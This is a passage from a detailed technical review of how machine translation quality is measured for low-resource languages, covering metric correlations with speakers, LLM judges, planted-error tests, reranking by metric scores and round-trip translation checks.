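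chrF and its close relatives benefit most from this. Learned metrics that compare the output with a reference probably benefit somewhat, and an LLM judge without a reference least. The filter therefore can't explain why SSA-COMET and Gemini beat chrF++, and it may have narrowed their lead. It could explain part of chrF++'s lead over COMET22.

AfriMTE did not filter its ratings by chrF, so it can be used to check the SSA-MTE figures. COMET22 has a higher average than chrF++ on AfriMTE, 0.33 against 0.28, but that average includes French, Egyptian Arabic and Swahili, which are well represented in XLM-R's training data. COMET22 still trails chrF++ in translation into Igbo, Kikuyu, Luo, Twi and Yoruba, which XLM-R was not trained on. For Luo, COMET22 scores 0.06 and chrF++ scores 0.28. COMET22 is therefore weaker in languages unfamiliar to XLM-R, though the SSA-MTE figures may exaggerate this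 weakness.

The filter also complicates comparisons between metrics and people. In Luo, SSA-COMET's correlation with a human judge is 0.77, higher than the 0.72 between the two judges. This doesn't show that the metric is a better judge than a Luo speaker, because the human figure comes from all 300 shared translations, while the metric's comes from a test set without the most awkward cases. SSA-COMET had also trained on thousands of ratings by the same two people, so it could learn their rating habits.

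Filtering the training data may also have taught SSA-COMET to mark down good translations in a dialect other than the reference's, because the remaining ratings include almost no excellent translations that look very different from the reference.

### Two WMT contests on African ratings

The WMT contest for automatic metrics used AfriMTE as an extra test in 2024. *Evaluating WMT 2024 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on AfriMTE* (Wang, Adelani and Stenetorp, 2024) reports each metric's correlation within each language pair, averaged across the pairs, and its correlation over all 2,815 translations pooled together.

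| Metric | Average within language pairs | All translations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| XCOMET | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| COMET22 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| chrF | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Every metric agreed less with speakers when the data was pooled across languages, and the figure for XCOMET, a larger relative of COMET22, fell by almost half. This may be because a metric can rank Swahili translations well and Luo translations tolerably, but score all the Luo ones too high or too low. Differences in how strict the panels were may also explain some of the drop. AfriCOMET 1.1 dropped the least, perhaps because its encoder treats African languages more evenly.

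In 2025 the organisers used the SSA-MTE test set, with Nyanja added. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the submitted metrics had a higher rank correlation than plain chrF, at 0.51. The best of them, a version of Google's MetricX-25 that uses references, reached 0.49. A prompted Gemma model reached 0.38, and COMETKiwi22, a widely used QE metric, only 0.24. Because the test data had passed through the chrF filter, the narrow lead over MetricX-25 is weak evidence that chrF is the better metric. SSA-COMET, which the researchers added for comparison, reached 0.63, but it had the home advantage already described.

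### Bhili and Fongbe

For Bhili, *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* compared its bilingual experts' MQM scores with chrF++ and spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits words into pieces. chrF++ agreed better with the experts in all four translation directions, but still not well enough to be a good guide.

| Direction | Kendall's τ, chrF++ | Pearson's r, chrF++ |
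|---|---|---|
| Bhili to Hindi | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Bhili to English | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Hindi to Bhili | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| English to Bhili | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Kendall's τ measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order, and it is usually lower than Spearman's ρ for the same data. Pearson's correlation is easier to interpret. From English to Bhili it is 0.20, so chrF++ accounts for about 4% of the variation in the experts' scores (0.20² = 0.04). The translations came from eight systems of very different quality, which should have made ranking easier. The researchers attribute the weak results to serious vocabulary errors, which MQM penalises heavily and chrF++ does not. They tested no learned metric or LLM judge, so the results show only that chrF++ is better than spBLEU for Bhili.

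COMET can fail badly on a language its encoder was not trained on. One example is Fongbe, which is spoken in Benin and has about 2.3 million speakers. Adjovi and colleagues had four language models translate 2,500 English sentences.

| Translating model | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 18.63 | 0.356 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 15.60 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 9.00 | 0.375 |
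| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 5.30 | 0.432 |

COMET ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of the other two metrics. Evaluators who speak Fongbe rated 50 sentences from each of the first three models, and their ranking matched BLEU's. The researchers didn't show them Qwen's output because they considered it too poor to be worth the evaluators' time. With only three systems, a random ranking would match one time in six, so the match is weak support for BLEU. The ratings do count against COMET, which ranked the evaluators' favourite last of the three. In Hausa, all the automatic metrics ranked Claude first, but speakers preferred GPT-4o Mini.

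The researchers suggest that XLM-R gives different sentences nearly identical representations, and they measured similarities above 0.99 (1 means identical). But they found the same in Hausa, which XLM-R does cover and where COMET put the weakest system last, so high similarity alone doesn't explain the reversal in Fongbe.

### Newer language models as judges

GPT-4 averaged 0.38 on AfriMTE in 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with native speakers on 160 translations from English into each of five languages. The speakers and the model scored each translation for meaning and for adaptedness, which is how well its tone suited an instruction such as "a casual message between friends". The figures are Pearson correlations with the speakers' scores.

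| Translation into | Gemini 3 Flash, meaning | XCOMET-XL, meaning | chrF++, meaning | Gemini 3 Flash, adaptedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Gemini did this without references, and giving it references made little difference. Its figures for Javanese and Khmer are higher than those of most metrics in the African studies, though the tests aren't directly comparable. Some of the project's translations were also very easy to mark down. With instructions added, the smallest translating model failed on 45.5% of the Javanese items, usually by writing in another language such as Indonesian. If the speakers' sample included many of these failures, a judge would get a good correlation just by recognising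 whether a translation was in Javanese.

Tone was harder for Gemini to judge, especially in Khmer, which has an elaborate system of polite forms. One speaker gave a Khmer translation 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, agreed with the speakers no better on meaning and slightly less on tone, even with extra time to reason.

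Smaller models that anyone can download are less reliable. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four such models rate more than 12,000 SSA-MTE translations with different prompts. The results below are Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model an evaluator's role | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
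| Instructions in English | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Instructions in the language of the output | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Model translates the output into English first | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Writing the instructions in the African language gave Gemma its best result and Aya its worst. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so errors in them may explain part of the difference. A prompt that works for one model can fail for another, so a team has to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one with all four prompts.

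Few teams carry out such tests. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers in the field's main archive and found 650 that mentioned LLM judges. Of these, 33 used them on multilingual or low-resource work, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges. The survey concludes that researchers tend to trust the models' judgments too much, often because other teams had found good agreement in English or a few other languages.

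### What a high correlation leaves open

BLEU ranked the three Fongbe systems in the same order as the speakers did, a rank correlation of 1. But the speakers gave those systems average scores between 1.0 and 2.2 out of 5, so an agency that chose the top-ranked system would still have published poor translations.

Requiring a minimum score does not fix this either, unless speakers have first established what the scores mean. Mehrabi and colleagues had language models score the same Yoruba texts with instructions in English and in Yoruba. With the Yoruba instructions, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale and Gemma's rose by 0.76. A rule to publish every text scoring above 4 would pass or reject the same text depending on the model and the language of the prompt.

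Scores also can't be compared directly across languages. In the Quechua example, one wrong suffix makes one word in four wrong. The same mistake in English, "from" instead of "to", affects one word in eight, so an equally bad translation would get a higher BLEU score. Learned metrics have the same problem, as the pooled WMT results show. A developer whose systems have chrF scores of 45 in Zulu and 50 in Hausa can't tell from these scores which system is better.

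Correlation is least informative about rare, serious errors. Imagine 1,000 translated medical instructions, ten of which give a dangerous dose. A metric puts the other 990 in exactly the order a qualified judge would, but places the ten dangerous ones at the top instead of the bottom. Each of the ten is then 990 places out, and each of the others ten places out, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × (10 × 990² + 990 × 10²) / (1,000 × (1,000² − 1)) ≈ 0.94.

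A metric can agree with speakers far better than any metric in the African studies did at the sentence level, yet give its ten best scores in a thousand to the ten translations most likely to hurt someone. Training doesn't necessarily correct this, because a learned metric is trained to minimize average error, and ten translations in a thousand contribute little to that average. A clinic would need qualified judges to find or write translations with wrong doses so that it could check how the metric scores them.

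## Stress tests and the effects of optimising a metric

A challenge set tests whether a metric detects planted errors. The tester takes a correct translation, introduces one error, such as a wrong dose in a clinic's instructions, and has the metric score both versions. The detection rate is the share of pairs in which the faulty version scores lower, and guessing would give 50%. In 2024, WMT applied the term more loosely to AfriMTE, which Wang and colleagues built without planting any errors.

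Planting errors in translations takes much less of a qualified judge's time than a correlation study does. One speaker can write the faulty versions, and nobody has to decide whether a translation deserves a score of 60 or 70. The results apply only to the kinds of error in the test set, so a metric that penalises every wrong dose may still fail to penalise a missing "not".

### Blank lines and the wrong language

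In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested COMET22 on very crude errors. They replaced an online system's translations from English in WMT's 2023 contest with blank lines, unrelated sentences, or the same system's translations into a different language.

| What COMET22 scored | Russian wanted | Ukrainian wanted | Chinese wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
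| Translation in Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation in Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Blank line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

A blank line should score 0, but with COMET22 it doesn't, probably because the metric's training data contained no blank lines. This rarely matters, because real translations nearly always score higher. The worst case was COMETKiwi22, a metric that needs no reference, which scored 8 of 550 German-to-English translations below a blank line.

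Output in the wrong language is a bigger problem. Producing Russian when the customer wanted Ukrainian lowered the system's score by only 0.025. If a tenth of the translations came out in Russian, the average would fall by 0.0025, too little for anyone to notice. Many low-resource languages have a larger related language that a system can produce by mistake, as the weakest model in Merx and colleagues' study did when it wrote Indonesian instead of Javanese. COMETKiwi22 can't detect this error because it receives only the source and the output, not the language the customer wanted.

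A system that copies the English source is also writing in the wrong language. A QE metric might well reward the copy, because it means exactly the same thing as the source. Any program that compares characters can find copies.

These tests cover only languages that COMET22's encoder was trained on. Unrelated text might not score low in Fongbe, where the weakest of four systems got the best COMET score. A team with a few hundred translated sentences can check this without a speaker of the language, by pairing each source and its reference with the translation of a different sentence and seeing whether the scores fall.

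### Fluent text unrelated to the source

Translation systems sometimes produce text unrelated to the source even when no tester is trying to make them fail. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) gives the example of a system that outputs "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for an unrelated source sentence. Such hallucinations used to be common in low-resource languages. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found average rates above 10% in low-resource directions for M2M, a family of open translation models. The output in these directions was also more often completely detached from the source than in better-resourced ones.

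*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that hallucinations completely detached from the source text are the easiest kind to detect. But one detector that was particularly good at finding them failed on output that repeats a phrase over and over, and nearly all the hallucinations in the study's Nepali–English data were repetitions. A detector's average score can therefore mislead for a language whose systems fail in a different way.

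*Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) tested how well general language models find hallucinated translations in 16 translation directions. It scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. In high-resource languages, Llama 3 70B beat the previous best detector by up to 0.16. In low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet beat the other language models by an average of 0.03, but the language models had a smaller advantage over older detectors. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are dated.

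Some tests are easier than checking a translation in practice. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gave models a source sentence and two candidate outputs, and had them pick the one with the hallucination. A buyer usually has a single translation and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

### Changed numbers, names and roles

Smaller errors are harder to spot because most of the sentence is right. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) planted five kinds of error in the English side of Sinhala–English sentence pairs and trained a detector to mark the wrong words. The detector uses the Sinhala source and the English text, but no reference translation. The table gives its F1 score on sentences that were not in its training data. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of marked words that are really wrong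 and R is the share of wrong words that the detector marks.

| Planted error | F1 |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 0.934 |
| A changed number | 0.933 |
| A different name, place or date | 0.916 |
| The sentence rewritten by a translation model on a very random setting | 0.828 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0.804 |

Swapped roles are the hardest errors to detect, presumably because every word in the translation still has a counterpart in the source, as when a source that says the manager contacted the client is translated as "The client contacted the manager". The differences between error types are approximate because about 43% of the faulty sentences contain two kinds of error but are counted only under the first.

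Software made all these edits, so the detector could have learned to recognise doctored English without using the Sinhala. To check, the researchers gave it correct translations paired with the wrong source sentences. It flagged all of them, compared with 4.5% when the sources were right, so it does use the source. However, when given one faulty and one correct sentence, a version trained without any Sinhala still picked out the faulty one 85% of the time, compared with 97% for the full detector. The planted errors are therefore often visible in the English alone, which makes them easier to find than a fluent mistake by a real system.

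The test does not cover dropped negation. The detector labels words in the output, so when "Do not take with alcohol" loses its "not", there is no wrong word to label. The closest error in the test set is replacing a word with its opposite, but that leaves a wrong word in the output. A clinic would have to test for missing negations separately.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight real systems. It flagged 433 from OPUS-MT (29%) and 51 from the smaller of two NLLB models (3.4%). Nobody who reads Sinhala checked the flags. Since the detector wrongly flags 4.5% of correct translations, all 51 of the NLLB flags could be false alarms. Synonyms are one known cause of false alarms, because the training data includes "said" as an error when the reference has "stated".

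False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 1,000 translated sentences are seriously wrong, and a detector catches 98% of bad sentences and wrongly flags 4.5% of good ones. It will flag about 10 bad sentences and 45 good ones, so fewer than one in five flagged sentences will be seriously wrong. The detector is still useful if a bilingual nurse has time to read 55 sentences but not 1,000. However, the 98% was measured on planted errors, and the detection rate for real ones is unknown.

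The same method is harder to use for translation into Sinhala, which an agency with English leaflets needs. The researchers used English software to find names, grammatical subjects and opposites. Few low-resource languages have such tools, so a speaker of the language would probably have to insert the errors by hand.

### Choosing the translation with the best score

Developers also use metrics to improve translations. A system can produce many candidate translations of a sentence, score them all and publish the one that scores highest. In an invented example with five candidates, the metric's errors average zero.

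| Candidate | Speaker's rating | Metric's error | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +2 | 72 |
| B | 75 | −5 | 70 |
| C | 62 | +14 | 76 |
| D | 66 | −6 | 60 |
| E | 72 | −5 | 67 |

Both averages are 69. The program publishes C, which won because the metric overrated it. This is a gain of 7 points on the metric, but a speaker would judge it a loss of 7.

The result isn't usually this bad. Suppose the ratings of candidates for one sentence have a standard deviation of σ, and each score is the rating plus an independent error. If both follow normal distributions and the correlation between scores and ratings is ρ, the scores have a standard deviation of σ/ρ. The best of *n* candidates then scores, on average,

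cₙ σ / ρ

above the mean, where cₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20). Each extra point of score predicts only ρ² extra points of rating, so the real gain is

cₙ σ ρ.

With a ρ of 0.5, a quarter of the gain in the metric's score is a real gain in quality. Selection still helps, and it helps more with more candidates, as long as the metric makes no extreme errors. The last column of the next table shows the effect of such errors when one candidate in 100 is useless (a rating of 0) but always gets the top score, as a fluent sentence in the wrong language might. The average rating excluding useless candidates is 70, σ is 5 and ρ is 0.5.

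| Candidates per sentence | Metric's gain | Average rating | Average rating with 1% useless candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 74.7 | 61.1 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 76.3 | 27.9 |

A flaw in the metric that hardly mattered when the program produced one translation ruins most of its output when it can choose from 100 candidates, because 63% of the sets contain a useless candidate and the flawed metric leads the program to choose it.

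Training a system on a metric's scores can go wrong in the same way, except that the system learns to produce the text that the metric overrates. Zouhar and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a model trained to raise its score on a metric produced "universal translations", which scored well whatever the source sentence was.

### How far scores and ratings drift apart

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a translation model produce 20 candidates for each English sentence in an English–Chinese test set. A metric then scored each candidate using the others as references, and the program kept the candidate with the best average score.

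| How the program chose | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| By COMET22 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| By BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

Selecting translations with either metric raised that metric's score and slightly lowered the other's. Results were similar with LLM judges. Selecting Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, a small open judge, raised that judge's average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET22 score from 81.6 to 80.8.

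These figures compare metrics with each other, but WMT's 2024 contest also had human ratings. Unbabel's Tower system, which used COMET to choose its translations, came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human judgment. The judges ranked GPT-4 first for English–Chinese.

Using a metric to choose training data seems safer. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million. Training on pairs selected with COMETKiwi led to better scores on every metric, including BLEU and chrF, than training on random pairs. However, each of the three metrics they tried for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on data selected with that same metric, so the scores couldn't show which of the three was best for selecting data.

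There is much less evidence for low-resource languages. The 2024 contest included Icelandic, which *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) classes as low-resource. That study chose translations with COMETKiwi22 and used other metrics to evaluate them in seven language pairs, but people rated only the English–Japanese translations. None of these experiments measured the gap between scores and human ratings in a language like Igbo or Fongbe.

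The gap between metric gains and real gains is probably wider for low-resource languages. In WMT's 2025 test on African languages, COMETKiwi22's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with speakers' judgements. If the correlation were the same among candidate translations of a single sentence, only about 6% of the metric's gain would be real (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Inconsistent judges lower the observed correlation, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

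### Which remedies work

Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier and giving a score of 0 to blank lines and to anything in the wrong language. This takes little effort, and a developer should do it both before choosing between candidates and before reporting scores. It works only if the identifier covers the language and its close relatives. An identifier that wasn't trained on Yugtun could easily label it as Siberian Yupik, or accept Siberian Yupik in its place.

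A common precaution against inflated scores is to choose with one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the 2024 contest by comparing Tower with each of its rivals. They measured how closely each metric agreed with the human judges about which system was better and how clear the difference was, with 1 as perfect agreement. COMET, the metric Tower had used, scored 0.828, while XCOMET scored 0.820 and MetricX 0.822, so switching to either would have gained nothing. Learned metrics tend to share errors because developers build them on similar encoders and train them on similar ratings.

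The same is likely true of AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET, which share a design, so a team that selects with one and evaluates with the other is not using a truly held-out metric.

chrF has no encoder and no training, so it should share fewer of these errors. It did poorly in the 2024 comparison, at 0.596. But in languages such as Kikuyu, where it is the better guide of the two, a fall in chrF is a stronger warning than it would be in Chinese.

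Combining several metrics can help a little. Pombal and colleagues trained a program to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations from systems that had not used COMET. They then replaced Tower's inflated scores with the predictions. Agreement with human judges was practically unchanged when Tower was compared with all its rivals, and rose from 0.678 to 0.685 when it was compared with only the strongest. A later variant, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866 across all rivals. This variant needs reference translations and several decent metrics, which most low-resource languages lack.

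A team with even one speaker can measure the gap directly. The speaker rates 50 sentences, each translated with and without selection, in random order and without knowing which version is which. Under the assumptions used earlier for paired ratings, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is precise enough to detect serious damage from selection, but not a small improvement.

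## What a round trip reveals and what it hides

Users of the first free online translators relied on round-trip checks, and Somers (2005) noted in *Round-Trip Translation* that journalists reviewing the software did too.

Call the forward system *f*, the system that translates back *g*, and the source text *x*. The output is *f*(*x*) and the back-translation is *g*(*f*(*x*)). A round-trip check compares the back-translation with *x*, either by eye or with a metric M. Over N sentences the metric gives

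(1/N) Σ M(g(f(xᵢ)), xᵢ).

An ordinary score, (1/N) Σ M(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), uses a metric M to compare each translation f(xᵢ) with a reference yᵢ. The round trip needs no references, which makes it attractive for languages with few translators. But nobody examines the translation *f*(*x*), the only text the leaflet's recipients will read.

### Four round trips

The Italian example below is a real one from Somers. The Spanish ones are invented.

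| Case | Source text | Output | Back-translation | Is the output right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass | The clinic opens at nine. | La clínica abre a las nueve. | The clinic opens at nine. | Yes |
| False alarm | Select this link to look at our home page. | Selezioni questo collegamento per guardare il nostro Home Page. | Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page. | Yes, nearly |
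| Repaired error | Take one tablet once a day. | Tome una tableta once al día. | Take one tablet once a day. | No: *once* is Spanish for "eleven" |
| Wrong code | Put the drops in the left eye. | Ponga las gotas en el ojo derecho. | Put the drops in the left eye. | No: *derecho* means "right" |

In the false alarm, the Italian is acceptable apart from a possible gender error, and *g* introduced the other errors. A good translation can therefore have a bad round trip.

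A good round trip isn't sufficient for a good translation either. In the tablet example, *f* left an English word in the Spanish, but *g* still recovered the intended meaning. In the eye-drop example, the system has learned to swap "left" and "right" when translating in either direction, so the second mistake cancels the first.

Any reversible distortion passes in this way. Let f₀ and g₀ be a sound pair of translators and *h* a change that can be undone, such as swapping two words. If f(x) = h(f₀(x)) and g(y) = g₀(h⁻¹(y)), then

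g(f(x)) = g₀(h⁻¹(h(f₀(x)))) = g₀(f₀(x)),

which is the back-translation that the sound pair would have produced. The shuffle test would probably miss the swapped eye as well. The crudest wrong code is copying: if *f* and *g* both return their input unchanged, every sentence passes perfectly. Somers found a half-copied case in Babelfish, an early online translator. It turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", and then back into "tit for tat".

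How much a pass is worth depends on three rates. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *q* the chance that a right output comes back with its meaning intact, and *r* the chance that a wrong output comes back looking right. Among the sentences that pass, the share with a right output is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)r).

Suppose 60% of translations are right, and the round-trip test passes 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A translation that passes then has an 86% chance of being right, and one that fails still has a 27% chance. If the test instead passes 90% of the wrong ones, a translation that passes has only a 57% chance of being right, slightly below the original 60%. A pass makes a translation more likely to be right only if the test passes right translations more often than wrong ones.

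For a low-resource language, an agency will rarely know either rate. Systems usually translate out of a little-known language better than into it, which raises *q*. But a system that often recovers the intended meaning of a garbled sentence will also have a high *r*.

### Why the early tests went badly

Somers had five free online systems translate four texts and then translate their own output back. The texts were two French tourism sites and two extracts from European Parliament debates, each about 100 sentences long. Across the 20 combinations, the BLEU scores of the forward translations and the back-translations correlated at −0.04. The correlation was 0.61 with the F-score, another measure of word overlap. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

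The back-translations often scored higher than the forward translations, especially when the forward translation was poor. Somers explains that these systems translated word by word when they couldn't analyse a sentence, and a word-by-word translation is easy to reverse (high *r*).

In a second experiment, Somers tested whether a round trip could show a user which texts are easy to translate. The experiment compared the tourism site for Marseilles and the two debates with three easy texts: a children's story, weather forecasts and phrasebook entries. The easy texts had better forward scores, but all six had about the same round-trip score.

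BLEU made the round trips look better than they were. One back-translation that no English reader would have passed, beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us", still scored 0.59 because it contains about two-thirds of the original's words. Somers conceded that the experiments tested the round trip only in combination with automatic scores, and wanted to repeat them with human ratings. Van Zaanen and Zwarts again argued against the method in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* (2006), this time using several systems. But Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený report in *M-GATE* (2026) that when people assessed the translations in a 2010 study by Aiken and Park, good round trips tended to go with good one-way translations.

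Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, suspected that the bad results arose because older statistical systems copied unknown words. A system that leaves "Biotech" in its German output loses points against the reference, but the word comes back intact on the round trip. A better system that translates the word may return "Biotechnology" and lose points on the round trip.

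To test this, they trained statistical systems for English paired with German, Czech and French, in both directions. They ran each system once with copying and once with unknown words deleted. With copying, the Pearson correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 in all six directions. Without copying, it was between 0.99 and 1.00.

The reversal is convincing, but the near-perfect Pearson correlations are less so. Without copying, the rank correlation, Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. German to English had a Pearson correlation of 1.00 but a τ of only 0.20, which suggests that one or two very weak systems account for most of the Pearson correlation and that the order of the others was close to random.

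### What the round trip predicts for neural systems

Neural systems copy fewer words than statistical systems do. Zhuo and colleagues found that an average of 9% to 10% of the words in a sentence passed unchanged between English and German, about half the rate of a statistical system. Most of these words were names that are the same in both languages. The researchers then tested two neural systems, mBART50 and M2M-100, on all 380 directions between 20 languages. BERTScore, in the table below, compares texts using a language model's representations of their words.

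| Correlation with the forward score | mBART50, trip starts in source language | mBART50, trip starts in target language | M2M-100, trip starts in source language | M2M-100, trip starts in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| spBLEU | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| chrF | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

A tester can predict the quality of English-to-Hausa translation much better from a round trip that starts with Hausa text than from one that starts with English text, such as an agency's own leaflet. The Hausa text is translated into English and then back into Hausa. The last step is the translation being tested, and the metric compares its output with the original Hausa. This requires some Hausa text but nobody who reads it.

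Each correlation covers many language pairs and a single system. It shows that round trips can distinguish a system's strong languages from its weak ones, which is useful to a developer with 200 languages to monitor, but not that they can distinguish a good translation of a leaflet from a bad one. The forward scores are also automatic, so the correlations measure how well round trips predict another metric rather than a speaker's judgment.

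Zhuo and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict forward scores from both kinds of round trip:

forward score ≈ w₁ × (trip from source) + w₂ × (trip from target) + b.

For mBART50, the predictions were off by about two BLEU points on average, and their correlation with the true scores was 0.94. The correlation was weaker in some directions into low-resource languages, at 0.77 when the source language was high-resource and only 0.22 when it was mid-resource. The low-resource languages in the study, such as Gujarati and Hausa, all had at least 160,000 sentence pairs, so the results provide little evidence about Fongbe or Yugtun. Zhuo and colleagues advise checking the formula on a small set of reference translations before using it for a new language.

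Choosing between systems by round trip is harder. On news text from WMT's 2020 contest, round trips from the source language predicted the scores of five systems with an average correlation of 0.58 over ten language directions. The correlation was 0.99 for German to French but 0.25 for English to Czech. Round trips from the target language did better, averaging 0.86, but on biomedical text they averaged only 0.47.

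For single sentences, the study compared scores from source-language round trips with human ratings and found correlations of 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. A QE version of COMET reached 0.47 and 0.64, and adding the round-trip scores raised these by only 0.01 and 0.02. A round trip therefore adds almost nothing where a decent QE metric exists. Many low-resource languages have no such metric, but they also lack the reliable *g* that a round trip needs.

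A tester can reduce the problem of private codes by using several back-translation systems. In Zhuo and colleagues' X-Check method, every *g* translates every system's output back, and each *f* receives the average of its scores. They tested the method on two statistical systems that copied heavily and three systems that did not. The correlation between predicted and true quality was −0.30 when each system translated its own output back, and 0.98 with X-Check. Another company's system is unlikely to share a private code, but it may have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

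### Adding a language identifier

Google's researchers used round trips on a much larger scale in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022). They translated English sentences into each language and back, then compared the results with the originals using chrF. A model can easily score well on this test by copying the English or writing in the wrong language, so they ran a language identifier on the intermediate text and dropped every sentence that was not in the right language.

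Of the languages in the researchers' 1,000-language model, 630 received a score, which required only that more than 10% of the output be in the right language. Of these 630, 268 scored above 30, which the researchers tentatively called "hopeful quality", and 147 scored at least 50, the lowest score among languages with paired translations in the training data.

Dropping the wrong-language sentences inflates the score of a system that produces many of them, so a stricter version multiplies the score by the share of output in the right language. If a language scores 50 on the remaining sentences but only 40% of its output is in the right language, its final score is 50 × 0.4 = 20.

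The identifier catches copying, and it catches the substitution of a neighbouring language if it can tell the two languages apart. It would pass *ojo derecho* because that is good Spanish. The researchers warned that a low score probably means a bad translation but that a high one "may well mean something other than high quality". Their score is therefore more useful for deciding which languages to hold back than which to release.

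### Language models and longer trips

Recent benchmarks use language models both to translate and to compare the original English text with its round-trip version, so the judge doesn't need to know the other language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip results and scores on LMArena, a site where users choose between chatbots' answers. The correlation covers only six configurations of three models and seven languages, all of them high-resource. LMArena's users also rate answers to all sorts of requests, most of them unrelated to translation.

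In the Lost in Translation test, models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. A language model deducts points for errors, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate was 97% on the high-resource chains, 78.5% on a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40% on one of Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model, Gemma 4 31B, had pass rates of 60% and 4% on the last two chains.

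These chains make each translation look worse than it is. If each of the five steps preserved the meaning nine times in ten, only 59% of texts would keep their meaning to the end (0.9⁵ = 0.59), which is about Gemini's average for the two low-resource chains. A chain's score also doesn't show which language caused the loss. Portuguese and Spanish probably contributed little, but a Guarani speaker can't tell from the 40% how well Gemini writes Guarani.

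Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the old objections to round trips largely no longer apply to modern models. They inspected awkward translations and found that stronger models often carried the awkwardness back into English because they were instructed to translate faithfully. They also wrote 60 texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and shifts in tone, and found that models ranked in much the same order on these as on the main test (ρ between 0.78 and 0.96). But both rankings come from round trips, so they would still agree if *g* were repairing errors in both tests.

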